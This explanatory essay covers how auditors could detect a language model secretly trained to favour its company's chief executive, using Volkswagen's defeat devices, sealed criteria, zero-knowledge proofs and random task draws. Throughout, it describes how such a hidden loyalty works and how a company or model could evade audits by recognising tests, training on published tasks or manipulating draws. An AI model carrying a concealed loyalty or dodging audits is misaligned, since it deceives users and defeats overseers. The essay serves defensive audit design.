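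Regulators did not find the discrepancy in their routine checks. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by testing cars on the road instead of in the laboratory. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments to measure nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, and drove the cars on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed within the limit except on a hilly route.

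The two highest-emitting cars had passed on the rollers of a state laboratory, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of roughly 0.043. On those figures, the first car emitted about 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Cold engines could not explain the difference, because the researchers began the road tests with the engines warm, which should have lowered emissions. Thompson and colleagues referred to the cars by letter and cautioned against generalising from three vehicles. The university reported in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that the two high emitters were Volkswagens.

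In the United States, about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 emitted up to 40 times the standard in normal driving, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen's *Diesel Issue*, a chapter of its 2016 annual report, reports noticeable discrepancies between test and road figures in around eleven million vehicles worldwide.

Poor coverage cannot account for all of this. The laboratory test imitates an ordinary trip through a city, and a car that behaved on city streets as it did on the rollers would have been clean on a great many real journeys. Regulators could have added more speed patterns and published those too, and the software could have looked out for them as well. They needed measurements that the car could not recognise as a test. (The agency later changed its methods with this in mind.)

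Auditors can imitate the road test by collecting a language model's answers from real use, but these will be harder to interpret than exhaust measurements, which can be compared directly with a legal limit. If a summary leaves out two paragraphs, the model may be showing a loyalty or just summarizing poorly. To tell which, auditors need to see how it summarizes the same document with another executive's name in it, and such pairs seldom occur outside a test.

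Auditors would also have more trouble looking inside a language model than researchers had with Volkswagen's software. Engineers had written Volkswagen's defeat device as explicit instructions, so Contag and colleagues could search for it once they knew what it looked like. They analysed 926 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406. A loyalty in a language model has no such lines of code to search for. And the wording of a prompt may be enough for the model to guess that it is being tested.

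### Tuning a model to a public leaderboard

AI developers already adjust models to public tests, for reasons unrelated to loyalty. On the leaderboard LMArena, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it cited the second place of one of them, Maverick, on this leaderboard. But Meta had entered an experimental version optimised for conversation and released a different one to the public. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. The released version later came 32nd in the same voting.

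Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, also found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the leaderboard before the release. LMArena disputed parts of their analysis. Still, publicising only the best of 27 versions raises the reported score even without any tuning, because some versions will score well by chance.

Visitors to the leaderboard wrote their own questions, so Meta had no fixed set to study. It only needed to know the method, which was that people voted for whichever answer they liked better. The two camps would have the same problem if they withheld only their 200 tasks, because the company would still know that the auditors compare five executives and count favourable answers, and it could prepare for that.

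The version of Maverick that took second place was not the one the public got, so its result doesn't fit any of the three ways of passing. Auditors can prevent such a substitution by requiring a frozen model and checking that customers receive the same one. These steps don't prevent confinement or recognition, because in those cases the auditors are testing the model that customers use.

### Why auditors might publish anyway

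A teacher who announces that the exam will cover all 144 products up to 12 × 12 does not object when pupils train for it, because a pupil who has learned them all knows the multiplication table. Here *c* = 1, so training to the test is the same as learning the subject.

Publishing the test has benefits even when *c* is lower. An honest company whose model favours its chief executive by accident, as Grok 4 apparently favoured Musk's opinions, can find and fix the problem before anyone is harmed. Outsiders can repeat the test and criticise it. In the example with 10,000 slanted answers and *c* = 0.95, publishing the test removes 9,500 of them without an accusation or a dispute. Auditors with a secret test might have caught the model and stopped all 10,000, but only if they could test it and somebody acted on the result.

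The economist Edward Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, worked out when announcing a test produces more effort than keeping it secret. He compares pupils with drivers whom the police want to stop from speeding. In an example with invented numbers, the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and the fine is $300. If the police hide, a driver who speeds on any given mile has a 10% chance of being fined, so speeding costs her $30 a mile on average. A driver who values speeding at $20 a mile slows down everywhere, while a driver in a hurry who values it at $50 speeds everywhere.

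Now suppose the police announce which 10 miles they are watching. Both drivers slow down for those 10 miles and speed on the other 90. Compared with when the police hid, the driver in a hurry speeds for 10 fewer miles and the other driver speeds for 90 more. In general, suppose the police watch a share *c* of the road, the fine is *F* and speeding is worth *v* per mile. Hiding works on drivers whose *v* is less than *c* × *F*. Announcing does better for those whose *v* is between *c* × *F* and *F*. Neither works on drivers whose *v* is above *F*.

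Lazear concludes that teachers should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test requires, because these pupils would not study if they could be tested on anything. More able pupils learn more when the requirements are vaguer.

A company with an accidentally biased model is like the driver for whom speeding is worth $20. It loses little by making the model treat the chief executive fairly on every task, and a secret test gives it a reason to do so. A chief executive who has installed a loyalty on purpose is more like the driver in a hurry. Here Lazear's argument seems to favour publishing the test, since fair behaviour on the published tasks is better than none.

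The comparison with a driver who slows down beside a police car fails at an important point. Nobody who sees her slow down concludes that she keeps to the limit for the whole journey, but an audit is meant to support that kind of conclusion about a model. If the model passes, ministries and banks may trust it with more sensitive work, which makes the loyalty that remains more valuable to the chief executive. Publishing the test may then leave the public worse off than having no audit.

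The penalties also differ. Lazear's driver is penalized separately for each mile on which the police catch her, so hidden police who watch 10% of the road deter her only mildly. In an audit, one clear failure could expose the whole scheme. If the model slants even a modest share of its answers, a secret test with 200 tasks is likely to include several slanted answers, so the chief executive faces a much greater risk than 10%. Secrecy therefore works better against the chief executive than against the driver, as long as the model cannot detect an unannounced audit.

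### Whether any loyalty test covers enough

The multiplication exam works because the teacher can list everything a pupil needs to know, but auditors cannot list every situation in which a general assistant might help the chief executive. The assistant could do so through a line in a news summary, a supplier recommendation, or a weakness left in a rival's code.

How much a test covers also depends on how broad the loyalty is. If the model acts on the loyalty only when it sees a code word that none of the 200 tasks contains, *c* is zero, and the company needn't train the model for the test. A broad loyalty will show up in almost any sensible set of tasks if the company has not prepared for them. But those tasks will be a small sample of what the model does, so training on them may leave most of the loyalty in place.

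Some uses are narrow enough for an audit to do better. A ministry might use a model only to route incoming letters to one of six departments. The model could then do little for its principal except misroute letters, and auditors could check it with thousands of letters of every common type. The ministry would be glad if the company trained the model on those letters until it sorted them all correctly. A high *c* against confinement is plausible here, though a rare phrase could still act as a trigger, and the test letters would have to look real.

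For a general assistant, auditors do not know how to calculate *c*, because they would need to know when the loyalty shows, which is what they are trying to find out. They could estimate *c* by having one team plant various loyalties in models and another team write the tasks without knowing what the first had done. But AuditBench gives reason to distrust such an estimate outside the laboratory. The agent's success rate fell by more than half when only the training changed, and auditors do not know which training a dishonest company would use.

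No one has yet produced evidence that a loyalty test for a general assistant has coverage near 0.95. Until someone does, the two camps can reasonably publish some of their tasks to help an honest company find its mistakes, but they should not clear the chief executive's model based on its score on tasks the company has seen.

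## Criteria fixed in advance and kept sealed

Two camps of auditors have to agree on a criterion before an audit, but the company doesn't have to know what it is. The auditors could sign a list of the 200 tasks and the 10-point threshold, lock it in a safe, and take it out after the chief executive's model has answered. Neither camp could then quietly change the threshold, and the company could not have trained the model on the tasks.

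If the written criteria are locked in a safe, whoever holds the key could still swap them. A cryptographic commitment removes the need to trust a keyholder. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) compares such a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope, except that anyone may copy the envelope and nobody has to guard it.

### How a commitment works

A commitment relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same one. The camps would proceed as follows:

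1. They write the whole criterion, from the question to the pass threshold, in one file.
2. They add a long random string to the end of the file.
3. They compute the hash and publish it, with both camps' signatures, somewhere with a reliable date. Kroll and colleagues suggest a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.
4. They run the audit and apply the criterion.
5. They publish the file, including the random string, and anyone can compute its hash and compare.

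Before the audit, the camps publish *h* = H(criterion ‖ *r*), where H is the hash function, *r* is the random string and ‖ means concatenation. After the audit, they reveal the criterion and *r*.

The random string stops the company from testing guesses. The same file always gives the same hash, so without the string, a company that guessed the file correctly could confirm its guess by hashing it. Nobody could guess the wording of 200 tasks, but the camps may want to seal the five parts of the criterion separately, so that they can disclose the suspected principals while withholding the tasks. Sealed separately, the threshold might be a line such as "fail above 10 points", and a computer could try every whole number up to 100 in less than a second. If the camps add 256 random bits to that line, the company also has to guess which of 2²⁵⁶ possible strings they used, which is infeasible. Each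 part needs its own string, because the camps must disclose the string along with the part, and a shared string would let the company test guesses about the parts that are still sealed.

A matching hash shows that this exact file existed when the camps published the hash. It doesn't show whether the test in the file is sensible, whether the camps followed it or kept it from the company, or what they already knew. If the critic spent weeks questioning the model before she signed, the tasks she already tried are not predictions, and the camps should replace them.

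A commitment also can't force the camp that made it to reveal the criteria. The camp may lose the random string needed to open it, or may have sealed nonsense. Kroll and colleagues note that observers can then see that something is wrong but not what. An oversight body could assume that the missing file was unfavorable to the camp, as American courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

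### Whom to keep out

If the criterion is sealed, an honest developer can't correct accidental favouritism before the audit. Its staff also can't point out flaws in the tasks until after the verdict, when the objection looks like an excuse.

The criteria may also not stay secret for long. In a black-box audit run through the company's own servers, the company can read each prompt as it arrives. It could start adjusting the model on the first day, unless the auditors have frozen the model by publishing a hash of its weights.

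The company can read anything the public can, so hiding the criterion from the company means hiding it from the public too. People who trust neither camp then cannot criticise the test until after the audit. Hiding it from the public alone would be worse than publishing it, because the company could train on the tasks while no outsider could see how narrow they were.

The camps could also keep the criterion from most of their own members, or let one camp write it alone. But auditors who have not seen the criterion cannot agree to it, and they can dismiss its result as easily as a scientist can an opponent's pre-registered plan.

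A leak is less likely when fewer people know the tasks. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking them, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among *n* people is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% for five people and 33% for twenty. The camps also want many signatures for credibility, so they have to weigh that against secrecy.

A commitment does not show whether the tasks have leaked, because copying a file does not change its hash. The auditors can limit the damage from a leak by writing and sealing their tasks separately. If ten auditors each write 20 tasks, one leak spoils a tenth of the test. If a model favoured the chief executive by 15 points in nine sets and not at all in the tenth, that would raise suspicions about the tenth author, although with only 20 tasks in a set the difference could be chance. Working separately also means that nobody else checks an author's tasks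 for mistakes.

### Sealing many criteria and opening one

A dishonest auditor can abuse commitments without breaking any cryptography. Suppose a critic of the company privately seals 20 criteria, each with a 5% chance of failing a clean model. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one fails it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one does, she can open it, show that the hash matches, and never mention the others. An auditor who favors the company can do the same with a criterion that the model passed.

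The remedy is a public register. The camps agree to count only hashes in the register, to name the audit each entry belongs to, and to open every entry they make by a fixed date. An unopened entry counts against the camp that made it. The critic would then have to show 19 passes alongside her one failure, and readers could judge the failure against those passes.

Researchers have designed similar records for government secrets. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges, law enforcement agencies and companies publish commitments to surveillance actions and together compute overall statistics without revealing individual cases. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system in which nobody can back-date an entry. Auditors need that property too, because a camp that could back-date a hash after seeing the results would not be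 bound by criteria fixed in advance.

### LIGO's blind injections

Physicists have tested themselves with fake signals whose details were kept sealed. LIGO, a pair of American observatories, looks for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that reach Earth when very dense stars or black holes merge. According to LIGO's account, its analysts and those of the European detector Virgo agreed in advance that a few colleagues could secretly add several fake signals, or none, to the data from a run between July 2009 and October 2010. The colleagues would record what they had done in an envelope, to stay closed until the analysis was complete.

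On 16 September 2010 a strong fake signal appeared. The analysts, who didn't know it was fake, calculated that noise would imitate it only about once in 7,000 years, and they wrote a paper announcing the first direct detection of gravitational waves. An independent committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. They learned that the signal was fake when they opened the envelope on 14 March 2011.

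Slides by LIGO (2017) call the fake signal a stroke of genius because it gave each scientist "reason to doubt" what he or she had believed beforehand. Neither those who dreamed of a Nobel Prize nor those who assumed the signal was fake could be sure whether it was real.

An arbiter could do the same to rival auditors by giving them several models under code names. Some would be clean, some would have a planted loyalty, and one would be the chief executive's. A critic who found slanted answers could not be sure whose model had produced them, and a friend of the company could not safely explain them away. Opening the envelope would also show how often each side had missed a planted loyalty and how often it had accused a clean model. AuditBench does not measure the second rate.

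The test sealed in LIGO's envelope was also badly made. The analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged in the direction of Canis Major, but the envelope recorded a black hole and a neutron star in another part of the sky. Within hours they traced the discrepancy to old injection software, which used an outdated model of the signal and had a sign error at one detector. The analysts could not have caught these errors earlier, because the injection had to stay secret from them.

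A similar slip in an audit might swap two executives' names and so reverse a gap in the chief executive's favour. The camps can catch some errors by trying the sealed tasks on open models on their own computers. For the rest, they need a rule for objections, since Kahneman's experience suggests that each camp will find flaws in whichever tasks went against it. The arbiter could release the tasks and hear objections before releasing the scores. The company may be able to work out the result if it recorded its model's answers, but the auditors would judge the tasks without knowing it.

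LIGO's method also relied on honest record-keeping. Evans (2015), in slides on whether someone could have faked a signal, pointed out that if an injection had gone in through the blind channel without a record in the envelope, "we would never know". The exercises were also long and stressful. Scientific American reports that the original two took 18 months and 6 months, and quotes Harry Collins, a sociologist who observed the team, as saying that the strain can damage people's home lives.

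### The Environmental Protection Agency's undisclosed driving tests

LIGO lost little by opening its envelope, since the injection team could always invent another signal. But when auditors disclose a sealed criterion, the company can train its next model on the 200 tasks, so the auditors need 200 new ones. After the Volkswagen scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) avoided having to replace its new tests by never disclosing them.

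The agency had already tried adding published tests, going from one driving pattern in 1972 to five by the time of the scandal, but Volkswagen's software recognised them. Critics called the agency's procedures predictable (Daly and Krisher, 2015, *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*). On 25 September 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the agency told manufacturers that it might test any vehicle using "driving cycles and conditions that may reasonably be expected to be encountered" in normal use, but it did not describe those cycles (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). Chris Grundler, who ran the responsible office, said, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are" (Cook, 2015, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*).

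The agency varied the standard driving patterns, invented new ones and measured exhaust on the road. Less than six weeks later, it accused Volkswagen of using a second defeat device in cars with larger engines, which emitted nine times the permitted amount in normal driving. EPA's *Learn About FCA Violations* credits the new tests with finding that device, as well as others in about 101,000 Fiat Chrysler vehicles. The agency identified at least eight undisclosed software features that altered emission controls in these vehicles. The Department of Justice alleged that these vehicles met the limits in standard tests but emitted far more in some normal driving. Fiat Chrysler settled in January 2019 and agreed to pay a $305 million civil penalty.

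This is good evidence that undisclosed tests catch software written to pass published ones, but weaker evidence about companies that expect undisclosed tests. The Fiat Chrysler vehicles came from model years 2014 to 2016, so the company had probably designed most of them before it knew the agency would do anything new.

The agency also kept its tests secret without committing to them in advance, so a carmaker cannot check whether it tried ten driving patterns and reported only the worst. This matters little for emissions, because a car should stay within the limits in any normal driving. It would matter more in a loyalty audit, where one set of tasks in ten might show a large gap by chance. Auditors who keep their tasks secret, as the agency did, should therefore still enter every set in a register.

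Three years after the scandal, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) found that the office choosing which vehicles to test had no written procedures for the new tests. Staff numbers had stayed flat while the number of cars grew, and the new tests added to the workload. The inspectors thought written rules would make the agency less likely to drop the tests when money was short. They also suggested telling manufacturers the general parameters of the screening but not its methods.

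### Proving a verdict without opening the criterion

Kroll and colleagues wanted to let an agency keep a rule secret and still answer for how it uses the rule. Tax authorities, for example, look for signs of evasion when they choose which returns to audit. If they published those signs, evaders would learn to avoid them. But if the rule is secret, an official could audit a personal enemy and claim that the rule required it.

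Under their proposal, the agency publishes a commitment to its rule before it knows which cases it will decide. For each case, it also commits to the facts it used and the decision it reached. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed facts, gives the committed decision. The public learns nothing else about the rule, the facts or the decision. If someone challenges the decision, a court can order the agency to reveal the rule and the facts.

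A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend wants to convince him that their colours differ without telling him which is red. He puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If they were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Proofs about computer programs work similarly. The checker asks random questions about a calculation the prover has already committed to, and a prover who cheated on a step has a negligible chance of answering them all correctly.

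In an audit, the sealed criterion would be the rule, the graded answers would be the facts and the verdict would be the decision. The auditors could prove that the average gap exceeded the sealed threshold without revealing the threshold or the tasks, so they could reuse the tasks on the next model. Reuse would work only if they had run the model on their own machines, because otherwise the company would already have seen the prompts. If human graders judged whether a summary favours the chief executive, the proof would show only that the auditors had added up those judgments correctly, not that the judgments were right.

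Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that checking a program against its specification does not show whether the specification is good policy. Kim (2017) presses this point in a reply to them, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that bias often originates in broader social processes and not in the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. A loyalty audit has the same weakness. If the sealed tasks never involve the chief executive's interests, the auditors can prove that her model passed without having tested whether it favors her.

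### Proofs about large models

A company can also use zero-knowledge proofs to show which model produced an answer while keeping the weights secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes that developers publish test results with a proof that includes a hash of the weights. This would confirm the score but not that customers get the same model, so the paper also suggests giving users a proof with the answers they receive, tied to the same hash. With such proofs, customers could have noticed that the Maverick model they received was not the one on the leaderboard.

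Until recently, this took too much computation for large models. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove a response of 64 tokens (word fragments) that the same machine had generated in less than a tenth of a second. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds for another system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper proposes a much faster check that samples parts of the calculation, but this check reveals some of the model's weights. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs, and judged that the overhead still blocked their use on frontier models.

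Two systems from November 2026 make that judgment look outdated. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one of them and compares it with the other, Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | Largest model in these results | Speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per inference | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one graphics processor | No |
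| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second on one graphics processor, in batches | Yes |

Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The audit of the chief executive's model uses 200 tasks in five versions each, for a total of 1,000 answers. If each prompt and answer together took 4,096 tokens on a model of that size, proving all the answers would take about 26 hours on one processor and cost about $64.

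Sable suits only models whose weights are already public, because its proofs would leak secret weights after about 20,000 uses. Its proofs also apply to a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, not to the original. The two versions agree on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time, so the company would have to give customers the converted version for the audit to cover the model they use.

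FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg, whose own system competes with it, describes gaps that would matter in a loyalty audit. By default, a proof checks a single token, and checking every token of a reply requires a looser standard. A reply that has been cut short still passes, so a company could remove the most damaging paragraph from the end of a summary. FlashProve also doesn't check the randomness used to generate a reply, which might let a company generate several answers and submit the one that looks most innocent. Sable covers the whole reply and fixes the randomness in advance. FlashProve also limits how many batches can be proved from one commitment to the weights, a limit that the design in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes.

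Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only which weights produced an answer, not whether those weights contain a secret loyalty. Proofs about training might eventually help show where a loyalty came from, but they are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 130.6 seconds of proving work for a 512-token challenge on a model with 13 billion parameters, whereas developers train large models on trillions of tokens.

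## Tests drawn at random after the model is frozen

Several people have to keep a sealed criterion secret for weeks, and any of them may leak it. In a lottery, the two camps instead publish a pool of, say, 100,000 tasks, wait until the company can no longer change the chief executive's model, and then use a random number to pick 300 to run. Nobody can leak the selection before the draw because nobody knows it. Outsiders can also read and criticise the whole pool in advance, which they cannot do with a sealed test.

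### The order of moves

An audit of this kind has five steps:

1. The camps publish the pool, with a number for every task, and the exact procedure for turning a random number into a selection.
2. The company commits to the model's exact weights by publishing their hash.
3. The camps and the company jointly generate a random number.
4. The camps use the number to draw the tasks, and run them on the frozen model.
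5. The camps check that the model customers receive matches the hash.

If they change the order, somebody usually gains an unfair advantage:

| Change of order | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The company freezes the model before the camps publish the pool. | A camp with access to the model can fill the pool with tasks that it already knows the model will pass or fail. An honest company also loses its chance to fix accidental favouritism. |
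| The parties generate the random number before the camps number the tasks. | Whoever numbers the tasks can choose which ones the draw selects. |
| The parties generate the random number before the company freezes the model. | The company works out which 300 tasks will count and trains the model on those. |
| The camps run the tasks before anyone generates the random number. | Somebody has picked the tasks by hand, and the camp that dislikes the result will say so. |
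| The company freezes the model after the camps have run the tasks. | The company can commit to a different model from the one the camps tested. |
| The camps check the customers' model only before they run the tasks. | The company can replace that model afterwards. |

Drawing the test tasks before the freeze does the most damage, because training a model on 300 tasks is far easier than training it on 100,000. Freezing the model before publishing the pool prevents the company from preparing it for any of the tasks. That order may be worth its drawbacks if neither camp can access the model while they write the pool.

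A model's behavior depends on more than its weights. The company also writes a system prompt (instructions that the model receives before each conversation) and may attach a search tool or a filter that edits answers. If the company commits only to the weights, it could add a line to the system prompt after the audit telling the model to protect the chief executive. The hash should therefore cover every file and setting that affects the answers.

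To check the model that customers use, an inspector in the company's data centre can hash the file on a disk, but also has to make sure that the servers run that file. Cryptographic proofs attached to each answer would confirm this where they are practical. An easier check is to send ordinary-looking questions to the public service from accounts that don't identify the auditors, and compare the answers with those of the frozen copy. With the same weights and settings, the answers should be nearly identical, though differences in hardware can change a few words.

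The hash also changes whenever the company updates the model, even to fix a harmless bug. The camps' verdict doesn't cover the new version, so they have to draw a new set of tasks. This is easier than replacing a sealed test, because the pool is already written and the company gains little from learning which 300 tasks came up last time.

### A random number that nobody controls

Neither camp would accept a random number that the other had chosen, and the company might trust neither of them. If they computed the number from a hash of the model's weights, the company could manipulate the draw, because it controls the weights. It could change one unimportant weight, see which tasks the new hash selected, and repeat until it liked the result. If the company had prepared the model for 90% of the pool, a fair draw of 300 tasks would include about 30 from the other 10%. In a million attempts, the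 company would very probably find a draw with nine or fewer.

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) shows how two people who distrust each other can produce a random result at a distance. In its example, Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car. In the simplest version, Alice picks a whole number and sends Bob a scrambled form of it, from which he cannot tell whether the number is odd or even. Bob guesses which it is, and Alice then reveals the number. Bob scrambles it himself to check that she has not changed it. A correct guess counts as heads and a wrong one as tails.

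Because a scrambling method that hides even this much might not exist, Blum's full protocol relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Bob multiplies two secret primes to get a number *n*. Alice picks *x* and sends him the remainder when *x*² is divided by *n*. With *n* = 21, for example, the remainder 4 could come from 2, 5, 16 or 19. A standard formula, the Jacobi symbol, gives −1 for 2 and 19 and +1 for 5 and 16. Bob sees only the 4, so he has to guess which sign Alice's number has. If Alice picked 2 and wants to claim 5 instead, she first has to find the 5, and the difference between them, 3, is a factor of 21. Finding it is trivial here, but Blum used primes of 80 digits, whose product nobody could then factor in a reasonable time. (Researchers have since factored numbers of that length, so a modern version would need larger primes.)

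Three or more parties can draw a random number together, using commitments like those that seal a criterion. Each picks a random number, called its share, and publishes a commitment to it. Once everyone has committed, they reveal their shares and add them up. Suppose the critic reveals 48,213, the company's friend 90,077 and the company 31,500. The total is 169,790, and they keep the last five digits, 69,790. If the critic picked her share at random and kept it hidden until the reveal, every five-digit result was equally likely whatever the other two did.

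One honest participant is therefore enough, so each camp can trust the draw because it trusts itself. Calandrino, Halderman and Felten consider this property necessary for the random samples used in election audits (*In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*). Real shares would be much longer than five digits. The parties would feed the result, known as the seed, into a public program that expands it into 300 task numbers, and anyone could rerun the program to check the selection.

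The method is weakest when the parties reveal their shares, because whoever reveals last can compute the result before anyone else and may refuse to continue if the draw looks bad. If the others then start again, a party can keep refusing until it gets a draw it likes. If they carry on without the missing share, the last party can choose between two draws. Five colluding parties who all reveal last could choose among 32, since each can reveal or withhold.

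Blum foresaw that either side might dislike the result and claim that the other never sent the required message. His protocol therefore requires signed messages, and in a dispute a judge collects them and enforces completion. The camps could give their arbiter a sealed copy of each share, to open if its owner refuses to reveal it. They could also agree that a refusal by the company counts as a failed audit. Otherwise, a company that expected to fail might refuse and argue about procedure instead.

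### Election audits and public dice

American election officials already draw samples like this in risk-limiting audits, which check a random sample of paper ballots by hand to confirm the machine count. Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes a public meeting at which officials rolled twenty ten-sided dice to generate a 20-digit seed. Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit* (2025) reports that ten employees took turns rolling dice for the state's seventh statewide risk-limiting audit. In Orange County, California, members of the public join in, and Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* publishes the seed so that observers can reproduce the sample.

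People who distrust computers may find dice more convincing than cryptography, but Calandrino and colleagues point out that dice are vulnerable to sleight of hand. An official could swap in a weighted die or make one side slightly sticky. Their criticism applies most strongly when officials use the dice to pick each precinct directly. If one die never lands below five, precinct 1,420 can never be picked, because all its digits are below five, and a cheat could alter the count there.

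In the proposed alternative, each participant rolls five dice ten times in private, writes down the 50 results, and puts them in a signed envelope in a transparent locked box. Officials open the envelopes in public and combine the numbers into a seed. A suspicious participant can bring her own dice. Refusal is less of a problem than in Blum's method for flipping a coin by telephone, because the officials already hold the envelopes and nobody can withhold their numbers after seeing the others.

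The officials must report their results before they generate the seed, and agree on how to number the ballots or precincts before they start sampling. Otherwise, as Calandrino and colleagues explain, a cheat could wait for the draw and then report false totals only for ballots or precincts outside the sample. The paper ballots are like frozen weights, since software cannot change a ballot already in the box.

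Two differences make the model audit harder. A ballot usually has a right answer that judges from both parties can read off the paper, but graders may disagree about whether a summary favours the chief executive. Officials also sample from all the ballots, so they can draw a conclusion about the whole election. The camps sample from a pool of tests they wrote themselves, so even a fair draw supports a conclusion only about that pool.

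### The chance of catching a loyalty

Let *f* be the share of the pool for which the company has prepared the model, so that the model hides its loyalty on those tasks. Let *p* be the chance that a task exposes the loyalty if the company has not prepared for it, and let *n* be the number of tasks drawn. Each drawn task then has a chance of (1 − *f*)*p* of exposing the loyalty. All *n* tasks miss it with probability (1 − (1 − *f*)*p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one exposes it is

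1 − (1 − (1 − *f*)*p*)ⁿ.

This assumes that the tasks are independent and that the pool is much larger than the draw. If the company has not prepared for any of the tasks and one in a hundred exposes the loyalty, a draw of 300 has about a 95% chance of catching it. If the company has prepared for 90% of the pool, the chance falls to about 26%. If the loyalty shows in only one task in 100,000, the chance is about 0.3% even without preparation.

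| *p* | *f* | Chance of detection with 300 tasks | Tasks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 0.3% | About 300,000 |

If the company has prepared for most of the pool, the camps can compensate by drawing ten times as many tasks, which is expensive but possible. But to detect the rare loyalty, they would need 300,000 tasks, three times as many as the pool contains.

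A larger pool helps by reducing *f*. Suppose the company can prepare for 10,000 tasks. If the pool contains only those tasks, *f* is 1 and the audit will never catch the loyalty. If the pool contains 100,000, *f* is 0.1, and an audit of 300 tasks with *p* = 1% will catch it about 93% of the time. A random draw is therefore most useful when the pool is too large to prepare for and the loyalty is broad enough to show in a reasonable fraction of the tasks.

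A pool with many tasks may still have little variety. The camps might produce 100,000 tasks by inserting different names and figures into 50 templates. The company might then need only a few examples of each template to prepare for the whole pool, since training can carry over to new questions, as it did in AuditBench. The camps should therefore vary the kinds of task as well as the details. However large the pool is, a model that recognises any audit task as a test is prepared for all of them.

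The formula also counts one revealing answer as enough to catch a model, which works only if clean models almost never give such answers. If a clean model gives a suspicious-looking answer to one task in 1,000, it has about a 26% chance of giving at least one in 300 tasks, the same as the chance of catching the loyal model whose maker prepared for 90% of the pool. The camps can reduce false alarms by comparing the chief executive with the other four executives, as their original criterion does, but they will then usually need more than one slanted answer for a verdict.

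Election auditors have a further advantage, because changing the winner requires altering a minimum number of votes. In a contest with 100,000 ballots and a margin of 10,000, a cheat must switch at least 5,000 votes, or 5% of the ballots. By the same formula, about 60 random ballots give a 95% chance of finding at least one switched ballot. If the margin is 200, switching 100 votes is enough, and officials need about 3,000 ballots for the same chance. Real risk-limiting audits use more elaborate statistics, but they also check more ballots in close contests, as Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit 2nd Supervisorial District Vacancy Election* explains. A loyalty has no such minimum, since the chief executive may gain all she wants from one slanted briefing, so the camps cannot work out from the stakes how many tasks would be enough.

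### Inspection games

Auditors may also lack the time or money to test every release of the model, and must then choose which to test. Mathematicians studied similar choices for arms control during the Cold War. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items from an assembly line, or of seismic events that might be nuclear tests. His analysis allowed for the other side tampering with the items beforehand to make detection less likely, much as a company might prepare a model for a published pool of tests.

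This work grew into the theory of inspection games, which treats the inspector and the inspected party as players who each respond to what the other is likely to do. In a small example, the company releases a model in spring and another in autumn, and the camps can afford only one audit. The chief executive wants to use a hidden loyalty in one of the two releases. An audit always finds a loyalty that is present, and she can see whether the camps audited the spring release. The auditors score +1 if they catch her, −1 if she succeeds and 0 if she never tries:

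| | She uses the loyalty in spring | She waits |
|---|---|---|
| The camps audit in spring | +1: they catch her | −1: they have no audit left, and she succeeds in autumn |
| The camps save the audit | −1: she succeeds | 0: they can audit in autumn, so she does not try |

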